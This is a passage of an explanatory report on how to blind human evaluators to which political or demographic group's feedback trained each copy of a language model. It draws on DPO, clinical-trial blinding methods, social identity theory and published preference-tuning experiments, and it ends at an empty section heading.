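# Blinding human evaluators to which group's feedback trained a language model

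## Who trains the model, who judges it, and what is hidden from the judge

Developers make a chat assistant in two broad stages. They first train a large language model, a program that predicts how a text continues, on a very large amount of text. Then they adjust it with human feedback until it tends to produce answers that people rate highly. This second stage is called preference fine-tuning, and its result depends on whose feedback is used. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model of this sort. They acknowledged that the procedure fitted the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their hired labellers and the researchers themselves.

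Suppose a research team wants to know how much it matters whose feedback trains a language model. The team tunes one copy of a model on liberals' ratings and an identical copy on conservatives' ratings, then asks a mixed panel of liberals and conservatives to score both copies' answers to new questions. The panel members are the evaluators. A feedback group is a set of people who share a trait and supply the training feedback, and a copy's training provenance is the group whose feedback trained it. An evaluator who knows that conservatives trained a copy may let her opinion of conservatives affect how she scores its answers. Blinding means hiding each copy's provenance from the evaluators.

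Separate studies have carried out parts of this design. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, come closest on the training side. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five prompt-and-answer pairs from a common pool, then trained separate copies of a model on liberal and conservative ratings, in equal numbers. But a language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the copies' answers; two human experts checked 50 of them and agreed with it about 85% of the time. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, controlled the comparison more tightly. Their two copies learned from the same questions and candidate answers, and differed only in whether the feedback was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican or the reverse. That feedback was synthetic,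 though, generated from survey data. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) used a politically mixed panel of human judges. In that study, 7,434 people gave 208,152 evaluations of AI answers, and the analysis compared liberals' approval with conservatives'. The answers came from leading developers' models, not from copies trained on different groups' feedback.

### From a rating to a changed model

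A prompt might ask whether a town should raise its minimum wage. The model writes two answers, and a rater marks one as better. The team stores the prompt with the preferred and rejected answers, and does the same for thousands of other prompts. For each stored pair, a training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable.

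Some studies ask raters to score each answer instead of choosing between two. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people typed their own prompts, read answers from up to four models and rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to the raters. The study used a slider partly because researchers can turn scores into a ranking but cannot recover scores from a ranking. Ali and colleagues had raters use five-point scales, then paired the answers and labelled the higher-rated one "accept" and the lower-rated one "reject".

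The mathematics starts from an assumption about raters, the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer y to a prompt x has some hidden worth r(x, y), and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another grows with the gap between them:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal worth gives a chance of one half. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained a separate reward model to estimate r from labellers' rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with a high estimated reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, cut out the separate reward model. They showed that the language model already contains an estimate of the worth, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison:

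r̂(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ].

Here π is the probability that the copy being trained gives to the answer, π_ref is the probability under the frozen starting model, and β controls how far the copy may drift from that model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, minimises −log σ( r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected) ) over the stored pairs. At first the copy and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the preferred answer has a 50% chance of winning. If training doubles its probability and halves the other's, the gap with β at 1 is log 4 and the chance rises to 80%. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO is much simpler to implement and steadier in training because it needs no reward model. Ali and colleagues used DPO to train their political copies.

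The formula doesn't refer to the raters, so a feedback group affects training only by deciding which answer is marked as preferred. If both groups rate the same pairs of answers, the pairs on which they agree push both copies of the model the same way, so the copies diverge because of the pairs on which the groups disagree. Each copy is also tuned on feedback from people who often disagree with others in their own group. When Ali and colleagues had liberals and conservatives rate how toxic an answer was, they found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is unanimity.

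DPO also acts on the whole answer. Suppose conservatives prefer an answer because of its position on wages. Training makes that position more probable, along with the answer's length, tone and spelling. A copy can therefore pick up traces of its feedback group that no rater meant to reward.

Feedback can also include written examples. Before the ranking stage of InstructGPT, labellers wrote sample answers and OpenAI trained the model to imitate them. That dataset had about 13,000 prompts, compared with 33,000 for the rankings. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The choice matters for blinding because writers put their own phrasing directly into the training data, while raters only choose among sentences a model wrote. Written examples would therefore probably leave more of a group's voice in the trained model.

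Some of the candidate answers in Ali and colleagues' study had a political slant before any rater saw them. The model that generated them sometimes received an extra instruction, such as "Answer as someone who votes for the Republican party" or a request to promote equality.

### Rater, researcher, evaluator

Most of the vocabulary for blinding comes from clinical trials. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the commentary on a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, defines blinding as withholding information about the assigned treatments from people whom it might influence, including patients, carers, data collectors, outcome assessors and analysts. The phrase "double blind" doesn't specify which of these people were blinded. Researchers who surveyed the investigators behind 200 trials described as "double blind" found 18 different combinations. The commentary advises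 naming each blinded role, and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, its counterpart for trial protocols, asks for the same before a trial begins.

In the study of the two copies, the rater gives the feedback that trains a model. A team could hide from her which model wrote the candidates, or that it plans to sort her ratings by politics. Ali and colleagues told participants that their responses would help train future models. If they had also told conservative participants that their ratings would train the conservative model, some might have rated as they thought a conservative should, and the two copies could have differed more than the groups really do.

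The researcher who analyses the scores can also bias the result by choosing whichever statistical method favours the outcome she hoped for. Clinical trials can guard against this by hiding from the statisticians which group is which. The *Detailed statistical analysis plan for the SafeBoosC III trial*, which concerns monitoring of oxygen in the brain, has two statisticians work independently on groups they know only as A and B. The team then writes two abstracts, one assuming that A is the experimental group and the other assuming that B is.

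An analyst can work from numbers alone, but an evaluator has to read the models' answers. Her blinding matters when a study claims that one copy of the model is better liked than the other. Her role is closest to that of the outcome assessor in a clinical trial. She should also be someone who gave no training feedback. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on their own labellers to judge InstructGPT, but they also tried labellers who had produced no training data and found that these preferred it to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. Using the same people for both roles would do more harm in a political comparison, because a liberal who returns as an evaluator may recognise the model she helped to train.

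### Hiding a label and preventing a guess

The team can easily hide the label by showing each answer without the name of its copy, in random order. The evaluator may still be able to tell which copy wrote an answer, so trial designers check for this separately. *Self-management education for adults with poorly controlled epilepsy (SMILE (UK))*, the plan for a British trial, has interviewers ask patients not to reveal which group they were in. At the end of follow-up, the trial team still asks each assessor to guess the patient's group, and statisticians can compute a blinding index from such guesses. An evaluator is unblinded once she can guess the source of an answer better than chance, even if nobody told her and she never mentions it.

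Drug trials prevent guesses by making the treatments alike. The CONSORT commentary gives the example of a placebo that matched a niacin tablet in taste, colour and size, and warns that slight but discernible differences can cause large bias. The team cannot simply remove the differences between the two copies' answers, because those differences are what the evaluator is there to judge. The commentary also mentions a comparison that nobody could blind, between the pain of drawing blood from the ear and from the thumb. Some comparisons of models may be nearly impossible to blind too, for instance when every question is about abortion, though guessing should be much harder when the questions are about cooking.

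Giving each answer its own code limits how much an evaluator can learn from one revealing answer. If every answer from one copy of the model is labeled A, a single plainly partisan sentence can show her which group's feedback trained that copy. She is then unblinded for all the other A answers, including the bland ones. The CONSORT commentary raises the same concern about trials that use one fixed code for a whole treatment group.

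### Why a feedback group is not like a product name

Teams that compare commercial assistants also hide names, since an evaluator may admire one company and dislike another. Evaluators rarely belong to either company, but they usually belong to one of the feedback groups being compared. An evaluator who guesses which group's feedback trained each model will therefore think that one answer came from her own group and the other from a different one.

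The contrast is imperfect because product names now have political associations. Törnberg and colleagues draw on an earlier experiment in which Grok appealed more to Republicans and Claude more to Democrats. Party still predicted participants' choice when they earned money for accurate answers.

Hiding which group trained a model poses a harder problem than hiding a product name, which removes nothing the team wants to study. Suppose liberal evaluators score the liberal-trained copy higher and conservative evaluators score the conservative-trained copy higher. This own-group preference could come from content preference, in which each side likes what its copy says or how it says it, or from identity-driven preference, in which each side rewards an answer because of the group it believes is behind it, whatever the answer says. Blinding should remove only the identity-driven preference. But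 deleting every sign of a group's values may also delete the reason one group's model suits people better than another's.

### What in an answer can give the group away

A cue is any feature of an answer that might help an evaluator infer which group's feedback trained the model. There are four kinds of cues, and all the sample wordings below are invented.

Style covers tone, length and layout. Asked about the minimum wage, one copy begins "Great question, there's a lot to unpack here" and the other "Short answer: no." An evaluator might guess from a stereotype, perhaps wrongly, that the chatty one was trained on liberals' feedback. Researchers can at least control length. Kirk and colleagues instructed their models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length would not sway the ratings.

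Dialect means the spelling, vocabulary and grammar of a place or community, such as "y'all should check with the county first" or "pop round to the council offices". It is probably a weak sign of whose feedback trained the model when the groups are defined by party, and a much stronger one when they are defined by country or ethnicity.

An evaluator can use topical emphasis, meaning which considerations an answer raises, to guess who trained the model. Asked how to choose a school, one copy writes about class sizes and a diverse intake, and the other about discipline and how much say parents have, but neither offers an opinion. Kirk and colleagues found some significant links between participants' identities and the topics of their prompts, but every topic drew prompts from people of varied backgrounds. Topic alone may therefore be weak evidence of who trained a model.

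Stated values make it easiest to guess which group's feedback trained the model. "Nobody who works full time should be poor" and "Government has no business setting the price of labour" each point to a side, and each is also the substance of the answer. An editor can remove "y'all" from a reply without changing its advice, but if she removes the sentence about the price of labour, the evaluator is judging a different answer.

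## How a guess about the training group biases a judgement

A liberal evaluator reads the conservative-trained copy's answer to a question about rent control and gives it 45 out of 100. Perhaps she found the explanation thin or disagreed with the advice. Perhaps she also noticed a phrase she associates with conservatives, concluded that conservatives had trained the copy, and took off a few points for that. Her score alone doesn't reveal how much she took off, because the feedback group can affect it by two routes:

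feedback group → content of the answer → rating

feedback group → cue → guess → rating

An evaluator's guess about the training group biases her judgement only if training leaves a cue in the answer, she guesses the group from that cue, and the guess changes her score. Loewinger, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking*, describe a case where the last condition fails. In their hypothetical trial, participants can tell two vitamin E supplements apart, but nobody expects either to work better, so knowing which one they took gives participants no reason to favour it. Similarly, an evaluator who correctly guesses that conservatives trained a copy of the model doesn't bias the comparison if she doesn't care which group trained it.

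Showing the answers in random order ensures that an average difference in scores comes from the copies, but part of that difference may still pass through the evaluators' guesses. Loewinger and colleagues therefore treat unblinding as mediation, in which the guess is a step between cause and effect, rather than confounding, in which an outside factor influences both. *Elucidating some common biases in randomized controlled trials using directed acyclic graphs* (Gabriel, Ocampo and Sjölander, 2025) describes similar routes in drug trials. A drug may work through the body, or through what patients and doctors believe about the treatment. If the drug affects those beliefs, researchers cannot in general calculate its bodily effect from the trial's data without further assumptions.

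A guess probably matters more when the score is a matter of opinion. According to the CONSORT commentary, blinding is particularly important for subjective outcomes, and a trial of psychedelic "microdosing" suggests why. Participants took either tiny doses or empty capsules at home, and 72% of their guesses about which they had taken were right. *The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’* (Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed the results to estimate what a perfectly blinded trial would have found. The drug's advantage on self-rated creativity fell from 6.4 points to 2.0. Scores on computerised thinking tests hardly changed, but the drug had shown no advantage on them to begin with. Rating a chatbot's answer from 1 to 100 is also a matter of opinion, so it is much more like rating one's own creativity than taking a test.

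### Why an evaluator might favour her own side

The usual explanation comes from social identity theory, which Tajfel and Turner (1979) set out in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* after a decade of experiments on favouritism. People want to think well of themselves, and part of their self-image comes from the groups they belong to, so they can improve it by seeing their own group come out ahead of another. On this account, a liberal who believes she is comparing "our" copy with "theirs" has a motive to score "ours" higher, whatever the quality of the answers.

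The experiments behind the theory, reported in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (Tajfel, Billig and colleagues, 1971), tested whether people would favour their own group when they had no self-interest at stake and no history of hostility. *Minimal Group Effect* (Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas) describes the procedure. Participants aged 14 and 15 estimated the number of dots on a screen, or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. The researchers then privately told each participant which group they were in, supposedly based on those answers but actually at random. Each participant divided money between anonymous others, knowing only which group each belonged to. Participants favoured their own group, and some gave it less money than they could have in order to widen its lead over the other group.

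Tajfel and Turner report that participants favoured their own group even when they knew they had been assigned to it by chance. But fairness also influenced their choices, so a group label does not make everyone favour their own side.

Tajfel and Turner describe an experiment that is closer to judging work than handing out money is. Turner had teams of three students discuss an issue and then rate the teams' performance. He told them that the task measured verbal intelligence. Arts students, who believed that verbal intelligence mattered for them, favoured their own teams more than science students did. Political evaluators may likewise show more favouritism on questions that are important to their side's identity.

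According to the theory, favouritism appears only when the evaluator identifies with the group, the situation invites a comparison, and she considers the other group worth comparing with. A study of liberal and conservative copies can easily meet all three conditions. Asking evaluators for their party just before the ratings could accidentally strengthen them. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report, from a 2017 meta-analysis, that making people's group identity salient was the most consistent way to increase bias in these experiments. Asking afterwards would be safer.

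Critics of the minimal-group experiments suggested that participants favoured their own group because they thought the experimenters expected it. Tajfel and Turner replied that only a tiny minority had any idea of the hypothesis, and that even they did not always conform to it. The dispute hardly matters for a study of language models, because a guess about the training group can change an evaluator's score in either case. A liberal evaluator might mark down the copy she thinks was trained on conservatives' feedback because she favours her own group, or because she thinks the researchers expect her to.

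A larger gap in the analogy is that participants in these experiments were rewarding other people, whereas a language model belongs to no party, even if everyone whose ratings trained it does. The minimal-group results make it plausible that evaluators would favour a model trained by their own group, but measuring how strong that preference is would take experiments that change the label on an answer.

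### How big the false gap is

A simplified model of the two-copy study, original to this report and using invented numbers, illustrates how a guess creates a difference between the copies' scores. Suppose a liberal evaluator adds g points to an answer's score when she thinks liberals trained the copy and subtracts g points when she thinks conservatives did. If she doesn't know, she leaves the score unchanged.

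Take the liberal copy first. Each right guess raises its score by g and each wrong guess lowers it by g, so its average score moves by g times the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones. For the conservative copy a right guess costs g points and a wrong guess earns them, so its average moves by the same kind of amount in the opposite direction. Subtracting one shift from the other gives the false gap, meaning the part of the liberal copy's lead that comes from guessing:

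false gap = g × [ (right − wrong on the liberal copy) + (right − wrong on the conservative copy) ]

Each term is a share of all guesses about that copy, including "don't know" answers. Statisticians use the same difference between right and wrong guesses as a blinding index.

Suppose g is 5 on a 100-point scale, and 60% of guesses about each copy are right and 40% are wrong. Each bracket is then 0.2, and the false gap is 5 × 0.4 = 2 points. With a modest grudge and guesses only slightly better than a coin toss, liberals would therefore rate the liberal copy 2 points higher on average, even if the two copies' answers were equally good.

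Bang (2016), in *Random guess and wishful thinking are the best blinding scenarios*, simulated the same mechanism in clinical trials. In one set of simulations, the treatment had no effect. On average, people who believed they had received it overstated their outcome by 0.2, and people who believed they had not received it understated theirs by 0.2. Right guesses exceeded wrong ones by 40 percentage points in both arms. The formula predicts a false effect of 0.2 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.16, which matches Bang's result.

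This kind of bias can easily look like a real effect. Szigeti and colleagues simulated trials in which 70% of patients guessed their treatment correctly, and those who thought they had the drug reported feeling better because of that belief. When the drug had no effect, 78% of the trials still showed a statistically significant one. When the drug's true effect was 3 points, the average estimate was 5.69. Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

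### Why a balanced panel does not protect the comparison

One remedy is to recruit as many conservatives as liberals. If conservatives have the same g and guess equally well, their false gap puts the conservative copy 2 points ahead, and the two biases cancel in the panel's average. Under these assumptions, a balanced panel gives the right answer if the team only wants to know which copy is better liked overall.

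But the team probably trained the copies on different groups' feedback to find out whether people prefer the model their own group trained. To measure that preference, the team subtracts the liberal copy's lead among conservatives from its lead among liberals. The guesses raise the lead among liberals by 2 points and lower the lead among conservatives by 2 points, so the difference overstates the own-group preference by 4 points.

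Suppose each side really prefers its own copy's answers by 3 points. The true difference between the panels is then 6 points, but the study reports 10. If neither side has any preference about content, the study still reports a difference of 4 points.

The table keeps g at 5 and varies the guesses. A positive gap favours the liberal copy.

| Guesses, in both panels | False gap among liberals | False gap among conservatives | Added to own-group preference |
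|---|---|---|---|
| 50% right on each copy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% right on each copy | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| 80% right on the liberal copy, 50% on the conservative copy | +3 | −3 | +6 |
| All right on both copies | +10 | −10 | +20 |
| Everyone guesses "liberal" for both copies | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% right on each copy | −2 | +2 | −4 |

A bias can appear even when evaluators recognise only one copy, for example when the liberal copy has an obvious habit and the conservative copy sounds like any other chatbot.

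Wrong guesses can also affect scores. If everyone thinks liberals trained both copies, every liberal adds 5 points to each copy's score and every conservative subtracts 5. The gap between the copies stays the same, but liberals' scores rise by 10 points relative to conservatives', which might be misread as conservatives disliking chatbots. Bang's simulations include a milder version of this pattern, in which people in both arms tend to think they received the treatment, and the bias was close to zero. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* likewise describes the bias as often negligible when people's beliefs don't depend on which arm they are in.

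If wrong guesses outnumber right ones, the gap reverses. Evaluators might assume that liberals trained the chattier copy when conservatives' feedback made it chatty. If 40% of guesses were right, a real own-group preference of 6 points would appear to be only 2, and the team might wrongly report that who trains a model hardly matters.

The team can also use the formula to calculate how large g would have to be to explain a measured preference. *Potential impact of unblinding on observed treatment effects in Alzheimer's disease trials* takes this approach to drugs whose side effects can reveal who received them, and estimates how large an effect of unblinding would be needed to explain the drugs' measured benefit. In the two-copy study with 60% right guesses, guessing adds 0.8 × g to the own-group preference, so g would have to be 12.5 to explain all of a measured preference of 10 points.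 If experiments with labels suggested that g is nearer 3, guessing would account for 2.4 of the 10 points.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

In the model, the bonus for one's own side equals the penalty for the other. This assumption is fairly harmless. If a liberal adds 8 points for a copy she thinks is liberal and subtracts 2 for one she thinks is conservative, the formula still works with g set to 5, the average of the two, provided "don't know" is equally common for both copies. In Bang's simulations with an overstatement of 0.4 and an understatement of 0.2, the bias with both arms unblinded was 0.24, exactly the value predicted by using their average, 0.3, for g.

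The bias is more serious if one group of raters cares more than the other about whose feedback trained the model. If liberals shift their scores by 8 points and conservatives by 2, and both guess right 60% of the time, the false gap between the two copies is +3.2 points among liberals and −0.8 among conservatives. These gaps no longer cancel, so a balanced panel puts the liberal copy 1.2 points ahead for reasons unrelated to its answers.

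The sign of g can also differ. Tajfel and Turner review older evidence that members of subordinate groups often favoured the dominant group over their own, but note that this was already changing among Black Americans, French Canadians and others. Straka, Jordan and Osornio (2025) found that the minimal-group effect was clearer among White children than among Black children. Suppose one copy learned from a dominant ethnic group and the other from a subordinate one, and evaluators from both groups mark up whatever they attribute to the dominant group. If g is 5 and 60% of guesses are right, both panels show a false gap of 2 points in the same direction. A balanced panel still shows the full 2 points, and the measured own-group preference does not change.

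The false gaps also fail to cancel if one group guesses better than the other. If liberals guess right 60% of the time and conservatives 80%, the false gaps are +2 and −6. The panel as a whole then favours the conservative copy by 2 points, and the own-group preference is 8 points too high. A team that checks only the overall rate of right guesses would miss this, so it should count liberals' and conservatives' guesses separately for each copy.

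The model's least realistic feature is probably its treatment of confidence. An evaluator who reads an openly partisan sentence may be sure of her guess and shift her score a lot, while one with only a hunch may shift it very little. Suppose right guesses move scores by 8 points and wrong ones by 2, because the right guesses tend to be the confident ones. If 60% of guesses are right, each copy's score moves by an average of 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 2 = 4 points. The two copies move in opposite directions, so the false gap is 8 points instead of 2, with the same percentage of right guesses. Szigeti and colleagues recommend asking people how sure they are, for the related reason that a guess alone doesn't show whether someone knew or was lucky.

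Finally, the model adds the same number of points to every answer. A real scale stops at 100, so guessing that an answer came from one's own side can barely raise a score that is already 98. Evaluators may also forgive a mediocre answer from their own side but not a terrible one. Szigeti and colleagues make the same simplification and acknowledge that the effects of a treatment and of beliefs about it may not simply add together.

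### When the cue is the thing being judged

Stated values are the hardest cues to deal with, because an editor cannot remove them without changing the answer. Suppose a liberal evaluator gives a score of 30 to an answer about the minimum wage that includes "Government has no business setting the price of labour". She disagrees with the sentence, and she can also guess from it which group trained the copy.

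How serious this is depends on what the team asks her to rate. If she is scoring how clearly the copy explains the way a minimum wage is set, the remark about government is only a cue to which group trained it, and her opinion of the remark shouldn't affect the score. If she is scoring how good the answer is, or how much she approves of it, the remark is part of what she has to judge.

An evaluator may also agree with an answer first and then guess that her own side trained the copy. Researchers on drug trials call it benign unblinding when patients guess their treatment because they notice they are getting better. They call it malicious unblinding when, for example, a side effect reveals the treatment and patients' expectations then affect what they report. Szigeti and colleagues could look for the difference by asking participants what had led to their guess. 55% mainly cited bodily or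 perceptual sensations, and 23% mental or psychological benefits. An evaluator who answers "its view of the minimum wage" could have guessed the group from that view before scoring, or agreed with the view and guessed the group from her agreement. If she scored the answer before guessing, the formula would wrongly count her guess as a source of bias.

The team could not safely remove this bias by comparing only evaluators who made the same guess, for example those who thought liberals had trained whichever copy they were reading. Loewinger and colleagues warn that this sort of comparison can make a beneficial treatment look harmful. The conservative copy's answers that readers mistake for liberal ones are likely to be its least conservative, so the team would be comparing the liberal copy with an unrepresentative sample of the conservative copy's answers.

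Loewinger and colleagues suggest estimating what the difference would be if everyone had the same expectations. One way is to randomly manipulate those expectations, independently of the treatment. The nearest equivalent here is to assign labels at random, so that some evaluators believe liberals trained the copy and others believe conservatives did. This could work well for an answer about cooking, but it seems less likely to work for the sentence about the price of labour, since few evaluators would believe that sentence came from liberal feedback even if it were labelled that way.

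Some of what psychologists have attributed to group identity may be a simpler liking for similarity. Deschrijver and Ramsey, in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity* (2025), repeated the minimal-group tasks without any groups. Participants learned only whether one other person had preferred the same painting, made the same estimate or got the same result from a coin toss. They gave 43.1% more money to a person who matched them. The University of Sydney's account of the study, *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025), says the reasons for this need further research. If people favour others just for agreeing with them, an evaluator could favour an answer that matches her opinion without thinking about who trained the copy.

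Feelings about a group can also shape a content preference. A liberal may dislike the sentence about the price of labour partly because she has heard conservatives repeat it for years. This is still a content preference, because she would mark the sentence down even if she never wondered who trained the copy of the model.

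## Training experiments on what a feedback group leaves in a model's answers

To use the formula for the false gap, a team has to know how often evaluators guess right, which depends on how much the two copies' answers differ. Several experiments have trained models on different groups' feedback and measured the differences. They found small shifts in tone and larger ones in stated positions. The size of both depended heavily on how hard the researchers trained the copies. None of the experiments asked people to read the answers and guess which group had trained which copy, so the results only suggest how well evaluators could guess.

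### How a group's traits get into a model

Raters can only reward what the candidate answers already contain. Suppose a team trains one copy of a model on British feedback and another on American feedback, and the model writes eight candidate answers about fixing a puncture. If all eight use "tire", British raters cannot reward "tyre". If one uses "tyre" and British raters tend to prefer it, training makes that spelling more probable.

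Training also reinforces traits that happen to accompany what raters chose. If the candidate answers that favour lower taxes are also shorter, length can become a cue to which group's feedback trained the model, even though neither group had a preference about length.

Researchers therefore influence the cues when they decide how to generate the candidate answers. Ali and colleagues sometimes told the model that generated the answers to respond as a Republican voter, as someone who believes in patriarchy, or as an empathetic person. Their raters probably saw some unusually warm answers and some unusually partisan ones, and could reward or punish both. Without such instructions, the answers would probably have varied less, giving raters less to choose between.

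British contributors writing example answers could use "tyre" or "whilst" even if the model never would, whereas raters only judge answers the model generated. Dialect should therefore be a much stronger cue in a copy trained on a group's writing than in one trained on its ratings. This is an inference from how the training works, since the experiments below all used ratings or labels.

The labels may also pass on a trait. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* that a biased judge could pass on a preference just by choosing between answers unrelated to it. However, the judge was a language model, and the results were uneven across traits. If human raters had a similar effect, a team could read every stored answer, find no sign of the group's views, and still train a copy that expresses them.

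### A slight difference in tone

Ali and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings by having each participant score five answers on five qualities. These included toxicity (rudeness, threats or attacks on a group) and emotional awareness (how well the answer identifies and considers the user's feelings). All the answers were to questions about gender, some of which came from collections that researchers had built to provoke bad answers.

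The team then compared two groups at a time, training copies of seven open models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, on an equal number of ratings from each group. Only 208 participants called themselves conservative or rather conservative, so each copy in the political comparison can have learned from at most about 1,040 ratings of any one quality. Those conservatives came from two countries, and German and American conservatives may not reward the same answers.

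GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from the trained copies as 0 or 1 for emotional awareness and from 0 to 1 for toxicity. The table shows the differences averaged over the seven models, along with Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how much the raters in each group agreed about toxicity.

| Copies compared | Quality scored | Average difference | Alpha within each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.39 and 0.33 |
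| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.35 and 0.44 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.38 and 0.38 |

All three differences were statistically significant but small. The liberal-trained copies produced about five more emotionally aware answers per hundred than the conservative-trained ones. Small differences are unsurprising given the low agreement within groups.

A difference this small would be a poor cue in a single answer. Suppose an evaluator reads one answer that is equally likely to have come from either copy, and guesses "liberal" if it is emotionally aware and "conservative" otherwise. With a difference of 0.049, she would be right about 52.5% of the time. If she is a liberal with a g of 5, her guesses would create a false gap of 5 × 2 × 0.049, or about half a point on a 100-point scale.

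An evaluator could guess more accurately if the team labelled all of one copy's answers A and all of the other's B. Suppose about half of all answers are emotionally aware and she reads 100 from each copy. If she guessed that the copy with more emotionally aware answers was the liberal one, she would be right about three times in four. Few evaluators would count so carefully, but they might form an impression that A is the warmer model. The calculation covers only this feature, so an evaluator who also noticed opinions, topics and phrasing could do better still.

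Conservative participants had rated the original answers more generously than liberals had, with about 27% higher odds of giving a better score for emotional awareness, yet the copies trained on their ratings scored lower than those trained on liberals' ratings. One possible reason is that DPO uses only the order in which a rater places two answers, so a rater who gives both the same score, whether 4 or 2, provides no information about which is better. If generous raters also distinguish less between warm and indifferent answers, their ratings train the copy less strongly towards warmth. Ali and colleagues did not test this explanation.

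The scores also depend on how GPT-4o-mini rates emotional awareness. Conservative readers might have found the conservative-trained copy just as considerate as the other one, or more so. Scores from a single model therefore can't show whether people prefer the copy their own group trained.

The differences appeared on qualities that the researchers had chosen because the groups rated them differently. The liberal and conservative copies did not differ significantly in toxicity, and neither did the two groups' toxicity ratings. This fits how DPO works, since copies diverge because of the pairs on which their raters disagree. A feedback group may therefore leave a cue in some kinds of answers but not others.

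### Differences that have nothing to do with the group

In other experiments, Ali and colleagues changed how they handled the ratings instead of who gave them. Training on all the individual ratings cut toxicity by 0.242 compared with an untrained model, while training on the majority's rating for each answer cut it by 0.158. Switching from a five-point scale to agree-or-disagree shrank the reduction from 0.242 to 0.198. Each change affected toxicity more than replacing women's ratings with men's did. A team that processed liberals' and conservatives' ratings even slightly differently could easily mistake the result for a political difference.

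The copies can also differ in competence. The researchers gave every copy 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. The liberal copy of Qwen3-14B got 60.3% right and the conservative copy 57.5%. For Wizard-Vicuna-7B, the liberal copy got 30.3% and the conservative copy 33.0%. The liberal copy scored higher for four of the seven models and the conservative copy for three, so the differences seem more likely to come from chance than from politics.

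An accidental gap in competence between the copies could still affect ratings. If the conservative copy happened to make fewer mistakes, both liberals and conservatives might rate it higher. This would distort a simple comparison of which copy people like better. It would not create an own-group preference, because the advantage would cancel when the team subtracted the conservative copy's lead in one panel from its lead in the other. Training several pairs of copies would show whether the advantage persists.

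### Copies that take different positions

Törnberg and colleagues measured stated values much more directly. They used OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys that includes the shares of Democrats and of Republicans who chose each option. For each of 500 questions on which the parties differed most, a model wrote eight answers, each beginning with the option it had selected. Fifty synthetic users then gave feedback. Synthetic Democrats always preferred an answer whose option had the most support among Democrats and rejected one whose option had the least. Synthetic Republicans did the same with Republican support.

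The researchers trained two copies of each of three models, one on feedback from a mostly Democratic group and the other on feedback from a mostly Republican group, and repeated this five times for each model. They gave both copies 160 new questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ widely. The two copies chose different options on 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B.

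A difference between two answers helps an evaluator identify the group only if it is in the expected political direction. To measure direction, the researchers took each chosen option's support among Democrats, subtracted its support among Republicans, and compared the results for the two copies. If one copy picks an option with 60% support among Democrats and 30% among Republicans, and the other picks one with 25% and 55%, the difference is 60 points. In all five runs of all three models, the Democratic-trained copy's answers were more Democratic on average. If direction were random, any one model would show this result in all five runs about 3% of the time.

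These percentages allow a rough estimate of how well an evaluator could guess which copy wrote which answer from positions alone. Suppose she sees both copies' answers to the same question. When the answers take different positions, she always recognises the more Democratic one and assumes the Democratic-trained copy wrote it. When they take the same position, she guesses at random. The last column gives the false gap for a Democratic evaluator with a g of 5.

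| Training | Questions with different answers | Right guesses, at most | False gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% | 70% | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% | 60% | 2.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% | 56% | 1.2 |
| Mistral-7B, gentler training | 3.8% | 52% | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, gentler training | 3.1% | 52% | 0.3 |

The right-guess rates are upper limits because some answers differed in the opposite direction from the feedback. A smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-0.5B gives an idea of how political the differences were. The model's two copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions, and the average directional gap was 5.7 points across all questions, or about 18 points on the questions where they disagreed. Evaluators would easily notice some disagreements of that size and might miss others.

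The gentler training used the same groups, questions and candidate answers as the main experiment, but it went through the data once instead of twice and made adjustments a third as large. It left the two copies nearly indistinguishable by their positions, so knowing that liberals trained one model and conservatives the other does little to predict how easily people could tell them apart.

In the small Qwen model, the share of different answers also rose with the amount of feedback, from 20.6% with 10 synthetic users per question to 26.9% with 20 and 32.9% with 50. The added users repeated the same preferences and expressed no stronger opinions. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact values could easily change.

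### Why real raters might leave a fainter trace

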